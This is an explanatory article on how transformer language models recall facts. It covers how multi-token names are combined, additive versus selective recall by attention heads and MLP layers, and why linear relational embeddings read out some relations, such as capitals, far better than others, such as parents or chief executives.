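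The most detailed evidence on real names comes from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

Two people with the same surname show what the model has to achieve. Michael Jackson was a singer and Peter Jackson is a film director. "Jackson" starts with the same vector in both names, and an attention head like head 7 in GPT-2 then adds information about "Michael" or "Peter". Suppose that the model decided whether someone is a singer by adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname, and answered yes if the total was above 4.5. The scores here are invented:

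| | Jackson (2) | Gabriel (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Michael (3) | 5: singer | 7: singer |
| Peter (1) | 3: not a singer | 5: singer |

The totals are right for Michael Jackson, Peter Jackson and the singer Peter Gabriel, but the highest total goes to Michael Gabriel, a name that belongs to no famous singer. Different numbers wouldn't help, because "Michael" has to score higher than "Peter" to separate the two Jacksons, and it then scores higher with every other surname too. If Peter Gabriel comes out as a singer, Michael Gabriel must as well. The model needs a step that responds to the combination of names, which a simple sum can't provide. Nanda and colleagues make the same argument with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, and the swapped names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

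In Pythia, attention in the first two layers (0 and 1) collected the athlete's name at its last token. For two-token names, the result was close to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Replacing the output of attention from layer 2 onwards with an average lowered accuracy only slightly. MLP layers 2 to 6 then combined the information from the two tokens. After these layers, a linear classifier could read the right sport from the vector for 86% of the athletes with two-token names. The sport was also readable when the model received the name alone, without any mention of sport.

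Attention followed by MLP layers therefore describes how the model handles these real names too, but the combining step was harder to explain. The Google DeepMind team first tested the idea that individual neurons each recognise a combination of first name and surname and directly output everything the model knows about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. But when the team disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact. Blocking the connections between MLP layers also hurt performance, which means that later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

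The team next proposed that the early MLP layers only scramble the summed vector, so that names with a shared part no longer look alike, and that later layers look up the facts. The strict version of this idea was also wrong. Information about the sport built up fairly smoothly across the layers, and the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames. Nanda and colleagues say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Pythia, at least, seems to have no layer at which it has finished recognising the name but hasn't begun to retrieve facts. The subject enrichment of the standard account may therefore start before detokenization is complete.

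When a text gives only a surname, the model has no first name next to it to attend to and has to find the missing information elsewhere in the text. For example, "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama depending on the context (*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, 2025).

### Do long and rare names make recall harder?

Long names are often rare, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names in 12 tokenizers. An increase of one standard deviation in a name's log frequency multiplied the odds that at least one tokenizer had a single token for it by 2.94, while an increase of one standard deviation in its length in characters multiplied those odds by 0.51. Comparing short names with long ones therefore also compares common names with uncommon ones, and a model has probably seen fewer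 facts about people with uncommon names.

The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues avoids this problem because the country stays the same. Llama 2 named the right capital for 95% of countries when the name was a single token and for 88% when it was split in two. Splitting a familiar name thus slightly reduces accuracy.

Differences in name length are larger between scripts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied how well models match names across scripts, including Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Devanagari names take about three times as many tokens as names in Latin letters, and longer names were harder to retrieve in isolation. But surface features of a name poorly predicted which items depended on the script, scoring 0.56 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

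The study also tried to shorten the names with five automatic methods of converting Devanagari into Latin letters. These cut the average name in the Qwen model from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but performance didn't reliably recover. Using the established Latin spelling restored it to within 0.004 of the result for names in Latin script throughout, in all nine combinations of model and language. The automatic methods produced that exact spelling for at most 4.5% of names. A spelling familiar from training seems to matter more than a small number of tokens, which fits the idea that detokenization relies on learned combinations.

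A single token can even be a disadvantage. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), models performed worse on Arabic names of one token than on names of several, especially when the single token was also an ordinary Arabic word. Such a name starts from the same vector as the word and has no other tokens to distinguish it. The tests involved spotting names in a text and finding answers in a passage, so they show that these names are hard to recognise but don't measure recall.

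The length of the answer also matters. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which the right answer first ranked top. Single-token answers did so at about layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first ranked top only at about layer 25 in both models, while the rest did so at much earlier layers. The paper attributes the first token's delay to the model having to anticipate the rest of the answer before producing it. Rarity could be part of the reason here too, because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole.

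## Is the answer looked up in one place or added up from several?

Once the vector at "Tower" holds what the model associates with the Eiffel Tower, the model still has to answer "France" rather than "Paris" or "iron". On the standard account, attention heads at the final position use the relation to retrieve the requested attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found less of this targeted retrieval than the account suggests. In their view, some components raise the scores of many things associated with the tower, others raise those of many countries, and "France" gets the highest score because both groups raise it. They call this kind of recall additive.

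Their main experiments used Pythia 2.8B and 106 prompts for ten relations. They wrote the prompts by hand because existing datasets did not always provide ones with a single clear answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" can be completed with "Paris" or "France", and in "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of" the model can copy the answer from the prompt. The relations they kept mostly have answers from a familiar category, such as sports, countries or cities. They found similar patterns in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B for two of the relations.

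### Two sets of candidate answers

Chughtai and colleagues compare the right answer with two sets of candidates. Set S contains the subject's attributes under any relation, and set R contains the relation's possible answers for any subject. When the subject is the Eiffel Tower and the relation is the country it is in, "Paris" is only in S, "Sudan" is only in R, and "France" is in both.

Words from both sets appeared near the top of the model's ranking. For the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" ranked first, and "golf", "baseball", "quarterback" and "hockey" ranked third to sixth. A word can rank second and still have a tiny probability, so these rankings only suggest that the model adds up evidence from two sources.

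For recall to count as additive, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Several components each directly raise the score of the right answer, relative to the average score across the vocabulary.
2. These components differ in kind, so the sets of words they raise are clearly different.
3. Their effects reinforce each other on the right answer, even if a single component would rank another word first.

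The final scores of any transformer are a sum, so the definition is informative only because it requires the components to differ in kind. Two identical heads that both raise the score for "France" would only make the model more confident. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the difference between additive and non-additive mechanisms with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive, or it could add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, and answer yes if the total exceeds 1.5.

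### Tracing a head's output back to its source

To find out whether a head responds to the subject or to the relation, Chughtai and colleagues split its direct logit attribution by source token:

contribution of token *k* to a word's score = attention weight on *k* × (vector at *k* × head's weights × scoring matrix, read off at that word)

A head's full contribution is the sum of its contributions from all the tokens it attends to. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 added 0.40 to the score of "basketball" from the subject tokens and 1.03 from the relation tokens, for a total of 1.43. It added slightly more to "games" from the relation tokens (1.08) but less from the subject tokens, so its total for "games" was lower, at 1.35.

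The researchers used this split to sort heads into three types for each relation. A subject head adds, on average over the relation's prompts, more than ten times as much to the right answer's score from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. A relation head adds more than ten times as much from the relation tokens as from the subject tokens. All other heads are mixed heads.

### Four kinds of contributor

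Subject heads read the subject's vector and raise the scores of words in S. Some are narrow, such as head 17 in layer 22, which raises "basketball" but no other sport. Others raise several attributes, such as head 2 in layer 17, which raises "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. These heads raise the same attributes whatever relation the prompt specifies. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds considerably to the score for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It probably does little harm, since the components that respond to "country" don't also raise "basketball".

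Relation heads attend to the relation tokens and raise the scores of many words in R, without favouring the right one. For Michael Jordan, the most important relation head for "plays the sport of" ranked "games" first, "soccer" sixth and "basketball" 31st. To test whether these heads depend on the subject, the researchers patched the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. If the outputs contained information about the subject, the patch should have made the right answer less likely. For sports, performance did not change on average. For countries, the right answer's probability didn't fall, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

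Mixed heads, such as head 15 in layer 22, read both groups of tokens. They use the subject tokens to raise the score of the right answer more than the scores of other words in R. They use the relation tokens to raise the scores of many words in R, often favouring the right answer there too. Their specialities don't always match the question. Head 25 in layer 18 seems to specialise in transport and consumer goods, but it may contribute to sports prompts because words such as "track" and "swimming" fit both topics.

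The MLP layers at the final position also raise many words in R. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the words they raised most included Niger, Georgia and Zimbabwe. The right answer was often quite far down the list, which changed little between subjects.

The following table uses invented scores to show how these contributions can add up to the right answer.

| Contributor | France | Paris | Belgium | Sudan | iron |
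|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP layers | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

No contributor scores "France" highest. The subject heads and mixed heads score "Paris" highest, the relation heads score "Belgium" highest, and the MLP layers score "Sudan" highest. When the scores are added up, "France" is 2.2 points ahead of "Paris". If these five words were the whole vocabulary, the model would give "France" a probability of about 84%. Removing any one contributor would shrink the lead but leave "France" in first place. Without the subject heads, the lead would be 0.4 points.

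In practice, some heads rank the right answer first on their own. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models still tend to add up several contributions because several simple circuits are easier to learn than one long one. Raising the scores of a few wrong answers does little harm as long as the right answer ends up well ahead.

### How much each contributor matters

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These are shares of the positive contributions only, and they leave out several components that lowered the score.

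The researchers also removed each contributor's direct effect on the final scores, but left its output visible to later components so that backup heads would not compensate. The table shows how much the model's loss rose for four of the relations. Loss measures error and grows as the model gives the right answer less probability.

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
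|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is a professor at the university of | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any of the four mechanisms significantly harms performance. Most cells of the table support this, but removing relation heads had little effect for macronutrients, and removing subject heads had little effect for sports. With only about ten prompts per relation, it is hard to know how stable these differences are.

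### What the head types leave out

Part of the pattern comes from the choice of ten as the threshold. A head with a ratio of 11 counts as a subject head and one with a ratio of 9 counts as a mixed head, although they behave almost identically. A lower threshold would turn some mixed heads into subject or relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues accept that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary and that the mixed category is fuzzy. The distinction between subject heads and relation heads is more reliable, because their ratios differ by a factor of more than 100.

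The ratio also depends only on the position that a head reads from, and that position may hold information from elsewhere in the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia 2.8B. They blocked every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, so that the earlier ones couldn't pick up information about it. They then checked where mixed heads ranked the right answer using the relation tokens alone. The right answer dropped in 11 of 18 cases. The average drop was 167 places, but a single case accounts for most of it, and the median drop was 2 places.

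The effect was clearer in Pythia 6.9B, where one head attended only to the relation tokens, yet raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had copied the athlete's sport to the position of the word "sport". When they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the same list of sports for every athlete. The head counts as a relation head by its ratio, even though it also uses information about the subject.

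This experiment explains how the head gets information about the subject, but not why the larger model relies on this route more. Depth can't be the reason, since both models have 32 layers. The larger model's longer vectors might leave more room for copies of the subject's attributes at later positions, but this is a guess. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits in general.

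Subject length may also matter. Choe and colleagues adapted CounterFact to single-token subjects and found that the relation token right after the subject became more influential in every model they tested. They suggest that a one-token name leaves too few positions for facts to accumulate, so the model uses the next position too. Attribution by source token would credit the relation with anything a head reads at that position, including facts about the subject.

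The method also can't split the output of an MLP layer, which reads only from its own position. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of questions with several right answers, works around this by blocking attention from the last token to chosen tokens and measuring how the MLP outputs change. Chughtai and colleagues tested the MLP layers by patching their outputs between subjects. For sports, this didn't change performance on average, but for some relations the MLP layers had a substantial indirect effect that depended on the subject. The researchers didn't explain those cases.

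Their choice of answers also favours the method. Most are common words such as countries and sports, and heads with several functions tend to write common words more strongly than rare ones. The additive pattern still held for rarer words, but the contributions of individual components were often harder to interpret.

### Adding or selecting

Additive recall and selective extraction make different predictions about what happens when the relation changes and the subject stays the same. In a strictly additive model, a candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

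score(answer, given subject and relation) = A(subject, answer) + B(relation, answer)

If the model adds separate contributions from the subject and the relation, changing "is in the country of" to "is made of" replaces only the relation's contribution, and the subject heads raise the score of "Paris" as much as before. In selective extraction, the subject heads' contribution changes too, because the relation influences which attributes they read from the subject.

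Misfiring heads support the additive version, and so does attention in Pythia 2.8B. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and all of them handled facts about countries. For example, head 2 in layer 17 attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. Attention also varied in other subject heads, but the researchers could not identify why.

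But strict addition can't account for all factual recall. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. Both cities are in his set S, and both are in R for "was born in" and for "died in". Since A is the same for both questions, B must favour Ulm over Princeton more for "was born in" than for "died in". For someone who was born in Princeton and died in Ulm, the reverse must hold. B can't meet both requirements because it doesn't depend on the subject. A model that answers all four questions correctly therefore needs at least one component whose contribution depends on the subject and the relation together.

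Addition is enough when only one of the subject's attributes fits the relation. The prompts in Chughtai and colleagues' dataset don't test cases where several fit, because no two of the ten relations ask about the same subject and share the same possible answers.

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied a harder pair, "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is". They traced 889 single-fact questions through Llama 2 7B, measuring how much individual neurons in the attention and MLP layers raised the log probability of the answer. At "Mozart", the lower layers gathered features associated with both "Maria" and "Leopold". Deeper layers combined these features with the relation at the relation token and the final position. The model began to favour the right parent only at those later positions.

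Part of this result follows from the architecture, since the vector at "Mozart" can't depend on a word that comes after it. The later rise is also compatible with addition, because "mother" might raise the scores of women's names in general, which would be enough to put "Maria" ahead of "Leopold". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* cites both Yu and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues as evidence that several mechanisms combine additively. The two groups agree that several positions contribute, but Yu and colleagues describe deeper layers that respond jointly to the subject's features and the relation.

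Yu and colleagues also found a failure similar to misfiring in two-step questions. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the vector at "mother" already favours "Maria" in the upper layers, because it depends only on the words up to that point. When the final position reads from "mother", it therefore picks up the mother's name instead of her spouse's. Of 568 questions about people, the model answered 52.3% correctly and gave the intermediate person for 42.4%. The final position drew more heavily on "mother" in the failures than in the successes.

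*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible selection mechanism, studied in small transformers trained on artificial facts. All the relations share the same possible answers, as birthplace and place of death do. In the paper's mathematical construction, the subject's vector consists of one block for each relation, containing the answer to that relation. The MLP layers keep the block for the requested relation and discard the others. The facts are stored in the subjects' vectors, so the same MLP layers work for every subject.

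Models trained in the ordinary way learned a similar solution. The researchers could approximate each learned subject vector as a sum of attribute vectors, one for each relation. When they froze a trained MLP layer and reset the subject vectors to represent new facts, the layer retrieved those facts without further training. This shows that a transformer can learn to select in this way, though a large language model has to handle names of several tokens and much messier text.

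*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) also points to late MLP layers. It examined facts that models had learned through finetuning (additional training on new text). One route to the answer used attention at the first entity and at the final position, which could come from a model that had never seen the tested relation. But the MLP layers near the end of the network had to come from a model trained on that relation. So what these layers did depended on the relation, though the result doesn't show whether it also depended on the subject.

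The most direct test of selection uses facts that change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so both clubs are in both S and R. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first tested whether the relation affects which heads read the subject's vector. At every layer, swapping the relation changed how attention to the last subject token was divided among the heads far more than swapping the year did.

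They then chose the 10% of heads whose attention to that token was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what these heads read from it. The model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts. Removing the contributions of random heads from the same layers, matched for size, changed it in 8% to 12%. So in these models, the relation affects how the model reads the subject, and the heads involved matter for the answer. Under a strictly additive account, the relation would not affect this reading. The disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues may be partly due to differences between the experiments, since they mainly used a smaller model and gave it no worked examples, whereas each prompt here followed five.

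Information about the year also reaches the final position directly, and the MLP layers there use it to favour one club over the other. Niwa and colleagues took the prompt for one year and added the signal that the final position would have received from the other year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two clubs, but at most 1% when they froze the MLP outputs at the final position. The MLP layers here raised the score of one member of R at the expense of another, whereas those in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments raised the scores of the members of R without favouring the right one.

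The effects of the two routes still roughly add. Niwa and colleagues let only the subject tokens read the year, then only the final position, and then both. In three models, the separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain, and in the fourth they fell 7% short. Each route's share depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the total for questions about which position a politician held, and 20% to 46% for questions about an athlete's team.

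## Why can some relations be read out with a linear map and others not?

A language model gets from the vector at "Tower" to the answer "France" through many attention heads, MLP layers and normalization steps, and most of that computation is not linear. For some relations, a single matrix can approximate all of it. Hernandez and colleagues found that such a matrix reproduces a model's answers about countries' capitals well. None of the linear maps they tried did so for companies' chief executives, even when the model knew the names. The model may recall the two kinds of fact in different ways, or it may use the same process for both, which a matrix approximates well for one relation and badly for the other.

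### How to build a linear map for a relation

A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates the model's whole calculation for one relation:

*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*

Here *s* is the vector at the last subject token after some middle layer, and *o* is the vector at the final position after the last layer, which the model turns into scores. *W* is a matrix, *b* is a vector and *β* is a single number. The same *W* and *b* have to work for every subject, so if they map Miles Davis to "trumpet", they should also map Cat Stevens to "guitar".

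Hernandez and colleagues don't train *W*. They calculate it from the model, using eight subjects whose answers the model knows. For each one, they work out how much every number in *o* changes when any number in *s* changes slightly. The table of these rates, called the Jacobian (*J*), describes the model's behaviour close to that subject. They then average over the eight subjects:

*W* = average of *Jᵢ*

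*b* = average of (*oᵢ* − *Jᵢsᵢ*)

In an invented example, each vector is a single number. For one subject, *s* is 1, *o* is 3 and the slope is 2. For another, *s* is 3, *o* is 6 and the slope is 1. The slopes average 1.5, which is *W*. The intercepts, 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and 6 − 1 × 3 = 3, average 2, which is *b*. For a new subject with *s* = 2, the LRE (with *β* = 1) gives 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 5. If the model's real curve is the parabola through those two points with those slopes, the true value is 4.75, which is close to the estimate because the curve bends only a little.

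The factor *β* corrects for *W* underestimating how much *o* changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change between pairs of subjects was about 2.5 times larger than *W* predicted for athletes' sports and 4.3 times larger for the birthplaces suggested by people's names. They suspect that the normalization steps, which rescale vectors, cause the underestimate. In GPT-J, raising *β* from 1 to 2.25 increased the average score across relations from 43% to 59%.

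That score, called faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top-ranked token, out of the whole vocabulary, matches the model's own. It measures agreement with the model, not truth, so if the model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful LRE also gives "Sydney". Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right, so matching the model also meant being correct, but not all later studies have done this.

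An LRE could agree with the model without capturing anything the model uses, so Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether they could use the map to change the model's output. To make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used an approximate inverse of *W* to calculate the change needed in his vector, made that change and let the model continue. They call the success rate of these edits causality. It was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, and the two were correlated across relations (0.84 in GPT-J).

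LREs can also find a fact that the model doesn't output. When a prompt gave a false answer twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the answer, GPT-J almost always repeated the false one. It ranked the true answer first in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while an LRE applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject did so in 54%.

### How much relations differ

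In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues reported faithfulness above 60% for almost half of their 47 relations in GPT-J. Scores were highest for word forms and stereotypes, such as comparatives of adjectives (98%) and the gender the model associates with an occupation (98%), and lowest for companies' chief executives (6%) and people's fathers (7%). The ranking was similar in GPT-2 XL and slightly less so in Llama 13B.

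Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B for the 28 relations whose subjects are named things, such as people, countries and companies (*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, 2026). Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
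| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 88% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 5 | 76% | 95% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58% | 40% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 54% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 7% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 7% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 5% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues scored every subject, including those the model got wrong, and chose the layer and *β* that gave each relation its highest faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues used one *β* for all relations and chose layers by causality. The figure for capitals is also coarse, because the dataset has only 24 countries and 16 of them were already used as examples in the prompt or to estimate *W*. Still, the same relations score lowest in both models, which were trained on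 different text.

### Does the number of possible answers explain it?

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations a linear map reads out worst have people or companies as answers. They suggested that a model can't linearly encode so many possible answers at a single layer and has to use a more complicated method.

Rohweder and colleagues tested a related idea, that relations are easier to read out with a linear map when many subjects share an answer. The average number of subjects per answer ranges from 1 to 189 across their relations. Its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 28 relations.

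This test controls for the number of subjects per answer but not for the size of the answer set, so it doesn't settle the original suggestion. Each country has its own capital and nearly every person has a different father, which gives both relations about one subject per answer. But the dataset contains 24 capitals and 968 fathers. The table shows that the relations with the most answers tend to have the lowest scores, though currencies have fewer answers than landmarks' countries and scored half as high in OLMo.

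### Does training frequency explain it?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, trace part of the variation to the training text. Rohweder and colleagues report that the study found linear relational embeddings (LREs) to be more faithful when subjects and objects often occur together in that text. For example, Paris and France appear together far more often than a typical politician and his father.

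OLMo's training text is public, so Rohweder and colleagues could count the documents that mention each name. Across the 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the number of documents mentioning the object alone, 0.46 with the number mentioning both subject and object, and 0.14 with the number mentioning the subject alone. These results are exploratory, since they come from a set of ten measures with no correction for multiple comparisons. The counts also miss aliases, and the joint counts include long documents where the two names appear far apart.

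The object result seems to conflict with another of their tests. They estimated how likely the model is to produce each answer token after ten generic openings, and this did not predict faithfulness (−0.11). The object result is based on how many documents contain the whole name, while this test measures the model's default preference for the name's first token ("New" for "New Delhi"). A relation whose answers are widely discussed places may therefore be easier to read out linearly even if those places aren't the model's default guesses.

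Frequency also seems to matter within a single relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo itself named both cities correctly. The LRE for capitals gave the right city for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 added countries, which are rarer in text. Sometimes it wrongly repeated the country's name, and for Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave "Paris".

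### Do the maps capture relations or broader properties?

An LRE that works may not be specific to its relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, mainly in GPT-J. They define faithfulness as agreement with the true answer, so their scores also drop when the model itself is wrong.

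Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several did well on others, with some scores above 70%. The map for the gender associated with an occupation also worked for university degrees and personal characteristics, and on characteristics it scored higher than the map built for them. Christ and colleagues then extended the collection to 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The maps for relations with countries as answers were interchangeable with each other, as were the maps for antonyms. They conclude that a linear map extracts a coarse property, such as "country of X", rather than a single relation. Some overlaps involve spelling. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because most superlatives start with the same token as the adjective.

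Shared properties would also explain why the maps compress so well. The 47 separate matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a trained network that builds all 47 from small shared components, using fewer than a million numbers. The network gave the right answer more often than the separately estimated maps, which were right 41% of the time on average. But on subjects it hadn't seen in training, it did worse in 13 of the 47 relations than always giving the most common answer would have. For whole relations left out of training, it worked only when the training set included a nearly equivalent relation.

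Rohweder and colleagues found which part of the LRE specifies the relation. They split the LRE into the subject term *βWs* and the constant *b*, which they call the anchor, and swapped one part between relations with the same subjects. If the anchor for capitals still gives capitals when paired with the subject term for largest cities, the anchor must specify the relation.

| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term from the paired relation | Anchor alone |
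|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The figures are numbers of correct answers. In three of the four rows, the borrowed subject term did about as well as the relation's own. So the matrix for largest cities seems to bring up cities connected with the country, and the anchor for capitals then favours those that are capitals. A subject term from an unrelated prompt about currencies did worse, getting six capitals and five largest cities right. The matrices are therefore partly interchangeable, as Christ and colleagues found for whole maps.

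The result also fits additive recall, in which the subject and the relation contribute separately to each answer's score. Addition is enough here because Canberra is a capital and Sydney is not, whichever country the question is about. The task would be harder if the same two places swapped roles between subjects, but that doesn't happen with capitals and largest cities.

Some maps succeed partly because they read out a coarse property, such as country, that many kinds of subject share. People, landmarks, foods and ethnic groups can all belong to a country, so it is useful for a model to represent "country" in the same way for each of them. A shared representation is less useful for the name of someone's father, which is rarely the answer to any other question. Christ and colleagues don't test whether this accounts for the low scores.

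### Does the subject's vector already contain the answer?

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation is easy to read out when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. When a prompt names the subject first, subject enrichment happens before the model has processed the relation, so they looked for a way to measure prominence without naming any relation.

Their entity lens uses the same averaged Jacobians as an LRE, but with the neutral prompt "[X] is known for" and reference subjects of the same type. For a country, the references are other countries. There are two versions:

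plain lens = average of *Jᵢs*

contrastive lens = average of *Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)

Both the plain and contrastive versions rank the whole vocabulary. The contrastive version removes what the subject has in common with the references, so for Russia it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". This can push the correct answer down the ranking when the references share it. For people whose native language is French, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the references were not French speakers and 665 when all eight were. In the plain version, the rank stayed between 55 and 82 regardless of the references.

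Using the same layer for all relations, the researchers found the rank of the model's own answer in the lens's list and took the median over each relation's subjects (on a logarithmic scale). The median rank was about 7 for capitals, about 17 for athletes' sports and about 5,000 for fathers. Across the 28 relations, the contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, higher than that of any frequency measure.

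The correlation was 0.76 when the researchers controlled for the number of subjects per answer, 0.76 when they controlled for answer frequency, and 0.78 with both controls. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out all relations about any one type of subject, such as people. They report no comparable control for how often subject and object occur together in training, so the lens and frequency explanations may be compatible. Frequent co-occurrence could make an answer prominent in the subject's vector.

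The model should also mention prominent facts more often in its own writing. The researchers let OLMo continue "[X] is best known for" and a similar opening, and checked whether the correct object appeared. For the 14 relations they could test, it appeared more often when the lens ranked it in the top five (correlation 0.57). OLMo named the country for 96% of cities, but the father for only 11% of people.

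The result is weaker in other models, where the contrastive lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary logit lens, which needs no Jacobians, did better in GPT-J (0.47 against 0.43) and in Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66). Since the logit lens doesn't use the relation either, this still supports the idea that the vector already holds the answer. The choice of neutral prompt matters more than the choice of lens. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.34 for "[X] is known for", and a line break before the subject raised it to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues added the line break after seeing low correlations and unusually large vectors at the first position of the prompt.

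The attributes rate measures how many of the vector's top tokens are words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. It did not predict faithfulness. The correlation was −0.40 in OLMo and close to zero or negative in the other six models. Faithfulness therefore depends on whether the vector makes this particular answer prominent, not on how many associations it holds in total.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the variation depends largely on which entities the relations concern. Given their own data, this seems too strong. Capitals and currencies are both facts about countries, yet faithfulness was 88% for capitals and 40% for currencies. The prominence that the lens measures is a property of the subject and attribute together.

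### Two groups of exceptions

The lens score predicts faithfulness worst at two extremes. Some relations have higher faithfulness than the score predicts, especially the gender of a name, a person's university and a landmark's continent. People aren't "known for" the gender of their name, so the lens ranks the gender low. But the LRE only has to choose between two answers, which Rohweder and colleagues argue it can do by elimination.

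For the gender of names, even saying that the map works by elimination may overstate what it does. The map matched the model's answer for 10 of the 19 names in the dataset, a faithfulness of 53%. If the model answers with only two words, a map that always gives the more common one would match at least 10.

At the other extreme are the relations whose answers are fathers, mothers and chief executives. The lens ranks these answers in the thousands or worse, and faithfulness is even lower than those ranks predict. Rohweder and colleagues say that the task is so hard that the score is at its minimum, so differences in the subject's vector no longer affect it.

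### Faults in the datasets

Some of the spread in scores between relations comes from the data. The most serious fault is that scoring counts only the first token of the answer. In the university relation, the first token of OLMo's answer was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that always returned "University" would agree with the model for 59% of people, the same as the faithfulness the researchers measured. So the score may not measure whether the map can connect a person with a university.

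Answers other than universities also share first tokens. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct answers start with the same token as another answer. The share is 61% for mothers and 58% for fathers. This makes the low scores for parents more striking, because an answer that confuses one John with another is still scored as correct.

The faithfulness scores for years were wrong for a different reason. OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". Both the model and the LRE produced the space first, so faithfulness for presidents' birth and election years was 100%. When Rohweder and colleagues put the space in the prompt, it dropped to 74% and 79%. With the uncorrected values, the correlation between lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74, so two of the 28 relations can change the main result substantially.

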